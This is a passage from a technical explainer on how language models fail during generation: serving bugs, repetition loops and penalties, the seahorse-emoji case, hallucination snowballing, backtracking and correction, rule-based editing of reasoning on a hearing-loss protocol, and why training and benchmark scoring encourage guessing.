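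Anthropic did not publish the share of requests that either token fault affected. It did report that a different fault, which sent requests to the wrong servers, affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour.

Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety tests and trial releases to small groups missed the problem. The company says its evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token might not change the final score. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where errors had appeared. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and complaints about them looked like random variation. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

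No prompt could have repaired either fault, because prompts do not change the code that runs the model and picks its tokens. Sending the same request again could help, since the top-k fault came and went between identical requests. Output checks could also have caught some of the damage. A search for Thai letters in replies to English questions would have flagged the stray greeting, though it would need exceptions for translations and quotations, and a parser would have found broken code. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

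Such checks do little when the software drops the best token, because the second-best is often an ordinary word in the right language. Engineers can find this fault by comparing the output with what a correct implementation produces. The small test program that Anthropic used to demonstrate the top-k bug returned correct results on ordinary processors.

### Why a repeated phrase keeps repeating

Even when the software works as intended, a model can repeat the same line until it reaches its length limit. Constrained decoding does not prevent this, because a grammar that permits a list of records usually permits the same record repeated a hundred times. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, found more loops in structured text than in prose. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21 percent of structured outputs and in none of its prose, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16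 percent of structured outputs and 7 percent of prose.

Repetition makes further repetition more likely because language models are good at copying. Some attention components, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current words and raise the score of whatever followed them. After ten copies of a line, ten earlier occurrences all point to the same next token. Chen and Wang measured the effect in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights by giving them sentences repeated up to 200 times. By the last repetition, the odds that a typical token would continue the loop were about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B and tens of millions to 1 in Gemma-2-9B.

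If the repeated line has ten tokens, each with the same probability p of continuing the loop, the chance Q of another complete copy is p¹⁰. If Q stays constant, the expected number of further copies is Q/(1 − Q).

| Probability of each token | Chance of another copy | Expected further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 99 |

These figures assume that the system samples from all the tokens. Under greedy decoding, every row of the table describes an endless loop, because the token that continues the loop is always the most probable one. A probability of 0.4 would be enough if no other token had more. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 also makes the loops in the last three rows endless, because one token reaches the threshold alone and the rule discards all the others. Chen and Wang call this a lock. With that threshold,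 71 to 100 percent of their test passages, depending on the model, were still locked over the last ten repetitions. None were locked when the models sampled from all the tokens.

In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues showed that decoding methods that seek the most probable text produce dull, repetitive output, and they proposed top-p sampling as a remedy. Better training data and larger models later reduced repetition, but it returned with reasoning models, which write long intermediate steps before they answer.

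In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a mathematics contest for school students. They counted a response as looping if the same long phrase appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model looped in 76 percent of its responses and a 32-billion-weight version in 37 percent. QwQ-32B looped in 4 percent, while OpenThinker3-1.5B, a smaller model trained on its outputs, looped in 30 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent to the easiest.

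If the small model had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly, it would have looped no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore argue that imperfect learning starts many loops, and they built an artificial task to show how. A model must walk through a graph from a starting point to a goal, choosing among five paths at one junction. In the training examples, the walker takes the correct path 70 percent of the time and returns to the start the other 30 percent.

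A model that cannot identify the right path spreads the 70 percent over all five, so each gets 14 percent. Returning to the start then becomes the most probable move, at 30 percent, and greedy decoding chooses it on every visit. A small transformer trained on such walks did loop between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5 percent of greedy attempts, although picking a path at random would have succeeded 20 percent of the time.

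Loops can also start from much smaller errors. In another version of the task, the right behaviour was to choose among the five paths with equal probability and try again after a failure. The trained model assigned slightly higher probabilities to some paths, and these tended to be the same ones on each visit, so greedy decoding kept returning to them. The model reached the goal in 44 percent of attempts.

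The selection rule therefore causes only part of the problem. It makes repetition certain when the weights have already made it the most likely choice.

### What temperature, penalties and training change

Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together and gives the model more chances to leave a loop. In the task with small errors, every positive temperature that Pipis and colleagues tried raised accuracy to about 99 percent. Temperature helped less where the model had not learned which path was right. In a version whose training examples included some wrong turns, a temperature of 1 brought accuracy to 72 percent, but the walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a model that had learned the task perfectly. Real reasoning models also mostly stopped looping at higher temperatures, but the small models still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

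Raising the temperature does not stop every loop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that loops of numbers persisted at a temperature of 1. Most of the closed commercial models on its benchmark had loop rates above 15 percent for numerical tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude Opus 4.1 series as exceptions. The paper also reports that a high temperature often makes reasoning less accurate.

Chen and Wang's experiments separate the effect of temperature from that of discarding unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, 54 of 360 structured outputs from Llama-3.1-8B looped to the length limit with the default settings. Keeping all tokens reduced the number only to 40, because the chance of escaping a loop was too small to help much within 3,000 tokens. Raising the temperature to 1 as well reduced it to zero, but the model then produced only 47 percent of the list items the prompts requested,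 down from 66 percent with the default settings.

A repetition penalty acts more directly by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount however often the token has occurred, which is too little to break a strong loop. With top-p at 0.9, a presence penalty of 2 raises the probability a token needs before the penalty to be the only one that can be sampled from 90 to 98.5 percent, and tokens in repeated text often reach that level. The frequency penalty subtracts more with each occurrence, so it eventually breaks any loop if it counts over the whole text. Many programs count over only the last 64 tokens, which limits how large the penalty can grow.

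The window also matters for a presence penalty, since some repeated passages are longer than 64 tokens. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) tested this penalty on a reasoning model from which researchers had removed many components to save memory. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the penalty raised the number of development problems the model solved from 71 to 86.

Repetition penalties also discourage repetition that a text needs, such as the names, brackets and keywords in program code. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that a penalty of 1.30 made a small model respond to a programming request with code that had broken syntax and ran to the maximum length in 22 of 30 attempts. A weaker penalty of 1.15 did no harm in that test but did not reliably stop loops.

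DRY, a widely used penalty on repeated sequences, grows exponentially with the length of the word-for-word repeat that the next token would extend. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count after every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. These marks come every few tokens in JSON, where loops are common, so the penalty stays small there. If the longest run between marks is six tokens, DRY can subtract at most 4.3 from a logit, compared with 13.1 for a run of eight. Chen and Wang found that DRY left 61 percent of locked passages with runs of six still locked, compared with 0.2 percent of those with runs of eight.

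Their remedy penalizes a continuation according to how many times it has already followed the same 24 tokens. The penalty starts at 0.8 after two occurrences and triples with each further one, reaching 21.6 after five. They tested it alongside DRY and in place of DRY's rule, on structured outputs from five models and on mathematics problems with two models.

| Method | Loops that reached the length limit, out of 1,800 outputs | Accuracy in mathematics |
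|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 319 | Baseline |
| DRY | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
| DRY and counting | 0 | No worse than DRY |
| Counting alone | 1 | About the same as the baseline |

DRY lowers accuracy on mathematical problems because derivations constantly reuse expressions. Counting alone avoids that loss, but it produced fewer of the requested list items than DRY on four of the five models. All three penalties also interfered with requests for exact repetition. With DRY, alone or combined with counting, the success rate on these requests fell from above 90 percent to about 10 percent. An operator would need to switch the penalty off for such requests.

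Stopping a loop does not guarantee good text either. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) found that, in texts about 16,000 tokens long, the DRY penalty reduced the share of outputs with loops from 95–100 percent to 27–38 percent. The penalty replaced exact repetition with more varied text, but the judged quality changed by at most 0.2 points.

A filter can easily detect exact loops early enough to save most of the computation a failed attempt would use. Whether a new attempt succeeds depends on how often the model loops on that request. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* recommends retrying before retraining, because a problem that causes a loop in one random draw may not cause one in the next. At a loop rate of 30 percent, three independent attempts would all fail less than 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent, a system would need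 20 attempts on average to get one output without a loop. Retries help least on hard problems, because those cause more loops.

Training can remove the preference that starts the loop. In their artificial task with small errors, Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples so that the walker slightly favoured untried paths. The retrained model solved every problem under greedy decoding and never went back to a failed path. This is strong evidence about the cause, but real reasoning does not come with a list of paths already tried. They suggest adding hints to training examples at points that are hard for a small model, but they have not tested this. Additional training with rewards made little difference to looping in the only pair of models they could compare, two versions of Phi-4.

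Another option is to edit the model's weights directly. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* describes small edits to Gemma 4 models that work without a repetition penalty and so avoid the penalty's effect on code. As its title implies, such edits fix only some loops.

### An emoji that does not exist

In September 2025, people noticed that ChatGPT got stuck when asked whether there is a seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, has no such emoji. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes how GPT-5 produced a string of horses, unicorns and sea creatures, contradicted itself several times, and eventually gave the right answer.

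The reply begins with an ordinary factual error, the claim that a seahorse emoji exists. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations from Theia Vogel, an AI researcher who analysed the case on her blog. Many people wrongly remember such an emoji, so the training data may contain their claims. A model could also infer that Unicode includes a seahorse because it includes many other sea animals. A seahorse emoji was proposed but rejected in 2018.

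Vogel used the logit lens to examine what happens next. This technique applies the model's output layer to activations from a middle layer, as if they had come from the last layer. It produces a rough list of the model's top-ranked tokens at that depth, rough because later layers will still change the activations. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using the older model GPT-2.

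*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) summarises Vogel's finding that the activations in the late layers represent something like "seahorse" combined with "emoji". This would work if the emoji existed, since a model writes a real fish emoji by combining "fish" and "emoji" in the same way. The output layer then compares the activations with a stored list of numbers for each token and gives the highest logit to the closest match.

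Suppose there are three features, with activations of 1 for "sea", 1 for "horse" and 2 for "emoji". Each token has a value for each feature, and the token's logit is the sum of these values, each multiplied by that feature's activation.

| Token | Sea | Horse | Emoji | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Rocket emoji | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

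A seahorse emoji would have a logit of 6, but the vocabulary has no such token. Softmax divides all the probability among the tokens that exist, and the horse and the fish get 41 percent each. These numbers don't show that the best match is missing. Real models use thousands of features, and small differences between them can determine whether a horse, a fish or a unicorn comes first.

The wrong emoji then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token. When the text introduces a seahorse emoji but a horse follows, a correction is a likely continuation. If the correction is still worded as if the emoji exists, the activations again combine "seahorse" and "emoji", and another wrong animal follows. The result can resemble a repetition loop, but a repetition penalty would only make the model output different animals. A higher temperature would not help either. In the example,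 a temperature of 2 would raise the rocket's share from 15 to 21 percent. Even a perfect selection rule running on faultless software could not choose the seahorse emoji, because there is no token for it.

Spicker argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct in this case and that it lacks only the means to express it. The first claim is doubtful, because a model that says the emoji exists is wrong about Unicode. The missing token explains why the answer continues with the wrong animals, but not why it starts with "yes". The lack of a single token is also not always an obstacle, since many models can build a rare character from several tokens. They cannot do this for the seahorse because Unicode has no seahorse emoji.

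This makes the error easier to correct than a loop. Stating in the prompt that Unicode has no seahorse emoji supplies the missing fact and removes the reason to attempt the emoji. A search tool can do the same by finding a page that explains the case. In reasoning mode, a model can make its failed attempts before it writes the visible answer, and at least one user reported that GPT-5 reached the correct answer this way after almost two minutes. These remedies are plausible but have had little systematic testing.

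A filter could check each emoji in a reply against its official Unicode name and reject every horse or fish presented as a seahorse. Sampling more replies would never produce a seahorse emoji, because none exists. If the model sometimes generates a reply that states this, the filter could let that reply through.

Models already differed in 2025. heise found that Gemini and Meta AI correctly answered that the emoji does not exist, while Claude did little better than ChatGPT. But Spicker lists a Gemini model among those that failed, so the version or the wording of the question may have mattered. Both successful chatbots also had information about the blog post on the phenomenon, so they may simply have reproduced the answer to a famous question. To test whether a newer model has overcome the underlying problem, a tester would have to ask for other plausible emoji that Unicode lacks and that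 nobody has written about.

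## Reasoning that skips a step or cannot take one back

ChatGPT's strings of wrong emoji began after it had written that a seahorse emoji exists. Errors in reasoning can spread the same way, because standard decoding never deletes a token. If the third step of a solution gives 12 instead of 17, the fourth step starts from 12, and the final answer is wrong even if the rest of the calculation is flawless.

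The model can still write a correction, as people do when they think aloud, which researchers call backtracking. The wrong step stays in the text, but later steps can disregard it. This makes a large difference in long solutions. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a fatal error. About 36 percent of solutions will contain no such error. If the model corrects half of its errors before they do harm, about 60 percent of solutions will succeed, and if it corrects nine in ten, about 90 percent will.

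### Wrong answers that lead to more false claims

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested how one error leads to others in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote 500 yes-or-no questions on each of three subjects: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began more than 95 percent of their replies with "yes" or "no", before working through the problem. Questions about primes and flights generally take more steps than a model can perform while producing one token, so the first word was often wrong. ChatGPT answered 39.9 percent of all the questions correctly and GPT-4 16.6 percent.

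The explanations that followed supported the wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. Asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it said no. When asked about their own false claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of them and ChatGPT rejected 67 percent. The low accuracy scores are partly due to the test's design. Every question on a subject had the same correct answer, so a model that habitually answered "no" would fail every question about primes. The separate checks are stronger evidence than the scores, and they indicate that most of the false claims did not come from a lack of knowledge.

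A higher temperature made little difference, but a better prompt helped a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", the models wrote out their working before answering. They then made no errors on the questions about senators, and erred on at most 10 percent of those about primes and at most 30 percent of those about flights. About 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because an error in the working can spread just as an error in the first word can.

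Newer open models still show the effect in long factual answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive claims by Qwen3 models of different sizes. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74 percent of the time in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, and 29 percent of the time in the 8-billion-weight model. After an unsupported claim, that risk was 1.08 times as high in the smallest model and 1.71 times as high in the larger one, which implies rates of about 80 and 50 percent. The larger model was more accurate in both cases, but its error rate rose more after an unsupported claim.

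A difficult topic could also produce several false claims in a row without one causing the next. To test for a causal link, Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the first and reduced the probability of tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. Across six models, this removed 35 to 74 percent of the unsupported claims in the rest of the response. The result supports the causal explanation, but the method has limited use as a remedy because an operator who can run the stronger model at every step could let it write the answer.

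### Training on mistakes and their corrections

In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared ways of dealing with skipped steps. They trained language models from scratch on school-style word problems that a program had generated, so they could identify every error exactly. Each sentence of a solution defines one quantity and computes it from earlier ones. The most common error is to start defining a quantity before working out the others it depends on. Once the model has written "Define Central High's Film Studio as", it cannot go back to work them out.

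A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, classified quantities as ready or not ready to compute with 99 percent accuracy across all cases, many of them easy. Just after the model had named a quantity too soon, the probe detected the problem only about 60 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues suggest that the error is detectable in the activations at this point because the model has moved from choosing a quantity to computing it. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1 (2024), an earlier paper in the series, traced many errors to activations that wrongly marked a quantity as ready or necessary. Some of these errors were detectable before the model had written its first step, so bad luck in sampling did not cause them.

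Ye and colleagues then used the probe during decoding to check each sentence after the model wrote it. When the probe detected an error, the program deleted the sentence and the model sampled a new one, up to ten times per solution. On problems with 23 operations, harder than any in training, accuracy rose from 78 to 80 percent. Beam search, which develops up to 32 likely solutions in parallel, brought no noticeable gain.

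The alternative was to put mistakes into the training data. At the start of a sentence, the program sometimes inserted a quantity that was not yet ready, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. The table shows accuracy on the same 23-operation problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free training | 78% |
| Error-free training, then probe and retry | 80% |
| Error-free training, then light fine-tuning on corrections | 63–79% |
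| Error-free training, then full training on corrections | 88% |
| Corrections from the start, insertion rate 20% | 92% |
| Corrections from the start, insertion rate 50% | 94–95% |

The models trained on corrections from the start used the same number of training tokens as the error-free model, so their training covered fewer problems. The 88 percent result took twice as many tokens. LoRA, the light method, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

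Training on so many mistakes did not make the models error-prone. With an insertion rate of 20 percent, a correct step still follows 80 percent of the time, so it remains the most likely continuation. These models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The mistakes could also be artificial. Inserting a step from later in the same solution, which requires no understanding of the problem, gave 91 percent accuracy at a 20 percent insertion rate, though accuracy fell to 61 percent at a rate of 50 percent.

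Retrying worked poorly even though the probe was 99 percent accurate, because its mistakes were concentrated among the errors it had to catch. A perfect detector raised accuracy much further, but a retry still only draws again from the same probabilities, whereas training changes which step the model is likely to write after an error. The experiment gives clear evidence of this difference, but only for one type of mistake in artificial problems and for models with no earlier training on corrections.

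### Backtracking in reasoning models

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, rewarding them for correct answers. These models often write "wait" partway through their visible reasoning and change course. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared open models with 3 to 9 billion weights. Depending on the benchmark, 21 to 55 percent of responses from reasoning models contained a self-correction, against 3 to 15 percent from ordinary models.

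Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply and compared the model's accuracy in the two cases. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's own text. A model that recovers from 80 percent of errors in user messages and 28 percent of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 65 percent. Fourteen ordinary models averaged 64.5 percent, while reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot.

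Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the ordinary models' blind spot by 89.3 percent. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B answered 11.7 percent of cases correctly without the word and 86.8 percent with it, compared with 84.3 percent with reasoning on. Forcing one token during generation can therefore bring out a skill already in the weights. But Tsui knew where each error was. When he took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as a user's text, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The results on planted errors are therefore weak evidence of how many ordinary mistakes "Wait" would repair.

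Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning collections contains no correction words such as "wait" or "hmm", while two large collections of reasoning text had medians of 30 and 170 per example. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Tsui used LoRA, the lightweight fine-tuning method that failed in Ye and colleagues' experiment. The two results may be compatible, since Llama's original training text probably included corrections. The tests also differed, because Tsui measured recovery from planted errors while Ye and colleagues measured accuracy on whole problems.

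How well reasoning models recover depends on how much of the reasoning is wrong. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning from nine open models and altered it at one of five points, for instance by adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. A model counted as recovering on a problem if at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer. In most settings the models recovered on nearly all problems, but they did worse when the change came early. A wrong step made the reasoning of eight of the nine models 9 to 32 percent longer. Every model had already solved all of the problems, which favours recovery.

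In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found much weaker recovery. Accuracy dropped sharply when they started the model's reasoning with a smaller model's entire failed solution, including its wrong final answer. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped, but accuracy stayed far below what the models achieved from scratch. Models evidently discard a single bad step among good ones more easily than a complete argument for the wrong answer.

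Backtracking also depends on the style of the reasoning. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased correct reasoning in more assured language, expressions of doubt fell by about half, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any planted error. However, Nyandwi and colleagues found that although reasoning models expressed uncertainty far more often than ordinary models, responses expressing uncertainty were no more likely to be correct than other responses, and often less likely.

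Reasoning models also have a mixed record of recovering from errors. When a judge model found a reasoning failure in a response to a mathematics problem, reasoning models still gave the right answer 40.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for ordinary models. On a test of logical reasoning, ordinary models did better, with 24.5 percent against 11.1 percent for reasoning models. These figures include lucky guesses, so they overstate how often a model repaired its reasoning.

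Skipped steps are especially hard for a model to correct because nothing in the text looks wrong. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) examined 20 cases in which DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, failed to find a path through a large network. In 15 of them, the model left out a necessary connection that it had listed earlier. In one of them, it wrote that the connection "is not listed" and continued. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Errors often began early and spread through steps that each followed sensibly from the last, although a new continuation from the same point sometimes succeeded.

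### Editing the reasoning while the model writes

If a model does not take back a bad step, a program can do it. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026), in *Answer Engineering*, tried this on a medical protocol in which the order of the steps matters. Sudden sensorineural hearing loss, which arises in the inner ear or the auditory nerve, needs urgent treatment, usually with steroids. Conductive hearing loss, in which something keeps sound from reaching the inner ear, does not need steroids.

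Two tests with a tuning fork help tell these conditions apart. In the Weber test, a doctor places the fork on the forehead. The sound seems louder in the healthy ear if the loss is sensorineural and in the affected ear if it is conductive. The Rinne test compares hearing through air and through bone. The affected ear hears better through air if the loss is sensorineural and through bone if it is conductive.

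The method works because the next token depends only on the visible text, here called the prefix. If a program replaces tokens i to j of a prefix with a new passage c, the model draws its next token from

P(next token | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, c, xⱼ₊₁ … xₜ).

After an edit leaves the text c, the model chooses its next words from exactly the distribution it would have used if it had written c itself. The deleted words no longer affect what it writes, whereas a mistake that the model corrects in a later sentence stays in the text and can still affect it.

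1. The model writes as usual, and a program compares the text with hand-written patterns after each token.
2. Suppose that the patient has lost hearing in the left ear and the Weber test is louder in the right. If the model writes that this suggests conductive loss, a rule detects the false inference.
3. The program returns to the start of the affected passage and has the model generate several alternatives. It rejects any that break a rule and keeps the most probable of the others. If none passes, it inserts a prepared sentence, such as a reminder to interpret the result in relation to the affected ear.
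4. The program discards the stored calculations from the first changed token onwards, and the model continues from the edited text.

Other rules replace an imprecise term or add a required statement. For example, once the text identifies sudden sensorineural hearing loss, a rule adds that the condition needs urgent treatment. The test measures whether the text recommends steroids, and no rule inserts that recommendation.

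Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia generated 1,000 cases of each condition from templates and gave them to Meditron3-8B, a medical model with 8 billion weights. An answer complied with the protocol if it explicitly recommended steroids for sensorineural loss, or did not recommend them for conductive loss. Times are relative to step-by-step reasoning on the same condition.

| Method | Sensorineural: compliant | Time | Conductive: compliant | Time |
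|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.5% | 0.31 | 1.6% | 0.34 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 25.1% | 1.00 | 58.9% | 1.00 |
| Selecting among finished answers | 39.5% | 4.49 | – | – |
| Rejecting bad passages only | 40.3% | 3.15 | – | – |
| Replacing and adding text only | 33.7% | 0.96 | – | – |
| All edits combined | 83.5% | 2.78 | 77.9% | 1.33 |

The step-by-step prompt mostly replaced one error with another. Without it, the model recommended steroids in 98.4 percent of the conductive cases, where steroids were the wrong treatment, and in only 54.5 percent of the sensorineural cases, where they were the right one. With it, the model recommended steroids less often in both groups. The edits improved results in both groups, so they did more than push the model towards one treatment. On sensorineural cases, they corrected 610 answers that had been wrong under the step-by-step prompt and made 26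 correct answers wrong.

This took an average of 17 edits per sensorineural case. In one example, the model opened three times with nearly the same premature diagnosis, and the program rewrote it each time. When the model finally produced a neutral opening, it soon misread the tuning-fork tests. An edit changes the text but not the model's weights, so the same error can return a few words later.

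### What the hearing-loss experiment leaves open

The baseline was very weak. Averaged over the two conditions, the unguided model complied in 28.1 percent of cases and the step-by-step version in 42 percent. A program that recommended steroids to everyone would have scored 50 percent. The edited version reached 80.7 percent, but a better model might have done as well without edits. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia tried two other medical models of similar size in small pilots, but no large commercial model.

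A better prompt might also have closed much of the gap. The edits drew on rules for interpreting the Weber and Rinne tests, so a fair comparison would use a prompt that states those rules and requires the model to apply them before naming a diagnosis. The experiment compares the edits with only one step-by-step prompt, so it cannot show how well the best prompt would perform. It therefore meets only part of the standard, which requires testing the best known prompt and filter before crediting a change to generation.

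The cases were also easy to write rules for. They varied in the patient's age, the affected ear and irrelevant details such as allergies, but the same few findings always determined the answer, so a short program could have given the right recommendation every time. The experiment therefore shows that local edits can steer a model through a known procedure. Real patients may have conflicting findings or several conditions at once, and each new protocol would need its own rules, written and tested by experts.

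### The case for checking finished reasoning

Selecting among finished answers performed poorly on the hearing-loss cases, but that result comes from one version of the method, which generated its candidates by a form of beam search. If the program had drawn four independent answers, each with a 25.1 percent chance of complying, at least one would have complied 69 percent of the time, and a reliable checker could have picked it. The actual rate was 39.5 percent, which suggests that the candidates shared errors or that the checker missed good answers.

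One advantage of checking at the end is that recognising a correct result is often easier than describing every way of going wrong. A programmer, for example, can test finished code without a rule for each bad line. Waiting also gives the model a chance to correct itself, whereas a program that reacts at once may interrupt sound reasoning that looks wrong at first.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using finished solutions to mathematics problems. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 60 percent of the problems with one attempt and 75 percent with a majority vote over 12 attempts. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have raised this to 88 percent. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 70, 75 and 91 percent.

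A probe distinguished right from wrong solutions well across different problems, but it was much less useful for choosing among the attempts. It reached 62 percent with the smaller model and 70 percent with the larger one. Part of its success across problems probably came from separating easy problems from hard ones, which does not help to choose between two answers to the same problem.

Asking the models to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points in both. When Yuan and colleagues requested revisions only for solutions they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point. Starting over worked better, probably because the failed solution no longer influenced the new one. Changing the activations during reasoning had mixed results. Steering them away from the direction that the probe associated with errors raised accuracy by at most 4 points. In a separate test on problems that a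 model solved only some of the time, subtracting that direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent but did not help the smaller one. Blending in activations from a correct solution reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero in one setting.

Retrying is therefore a sensible first choice when correct answers appear reasonably often and a test or a vote can identify them. It takes a lot of computation when solutions are long, and it fails when every attempt skips the same step. Editing during generation suits procedures with explicit rules, where a program can recognise errors as soon as they appear.

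### Text generators that can revise earlier tokens

Diffusion language models, which apply the idea behind diffusion image generators to text, offer a different way to take back a step. In a common design, the model starts with a row of blank positions and fills in some of them on each pass, using the tokens on both sides. The basic version never changes a position after filling it, so a wrong token is as permanent as in ordinary decoding. With remasking, the sampler blanks some of the filled positions again between passes, and the model chooses new tokens for them based on the rest of the text. The model could then use the last line of a solution to correct an error in the first.

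The sampler still has to decide which tokens to blank. If it chooses those to which the model assigns a low probability, it will miss confident errors. In the ordinary language models that Chakrabarti studied, uncertainty rose at the start of a false claim and fell by half within one token, while the effects of the claim lasted longer. If diffusion models behave the same way, remasking will be limited in the same way as Ye and colleagues' retries, because the detector will miss many of the errors that matter even though the generator can go back.

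## Invented answers to factual questions

A generator that can go back and change a token must still detect the error, and an invented fact often looks just like a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

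Researchers call a fluent but false or unsupported statement a hallucination. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. The prompt told the model to reply with the day and month if it knew them. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A format check would have passed all three because they had the requested form, and the prompt had already asked for a date only if the model knew it.

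### Why training on text leads to guessing

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result, called a base model, rarely makes mistakes in spelling or brackets because these follow patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday is not in the training text, the model's best prediction is to spread its probability over plausible dates.

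Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing generation with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements to judge are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge if a program accepts the statements to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. For every base model,

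share of errors generated ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. For birthdays V/E is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements differs from their true frequency. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore also write wrong ones.

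A second theorem gives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once helps estimate how much the text left out. Similarly, if a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. This method goes back to Alan Turing.

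Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is hardly higher than this minimum, so the bound is nearly exact in their idealised setting. False statements in real training text would raise the rate, while the clues that often accompany real facts would lower it.

### Why scoring keeps the habit

After pretraining, developers train the model further with examples and rewards, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models work against this goal. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

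Suppose a model's best guess has a probability p of being right. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores none, a guess has an expected score of p and declining to answer scores 0. Guessing therefore always has the higher expected score, even when the model is guessing a birthday and p is 1/365. If a wrong answer loses m points, the expected score of a guess is p − (1 − p)m. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and setting m = t/(1 − t). With this penalty, a guess has a positive expected score only if p is greater than t.

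| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

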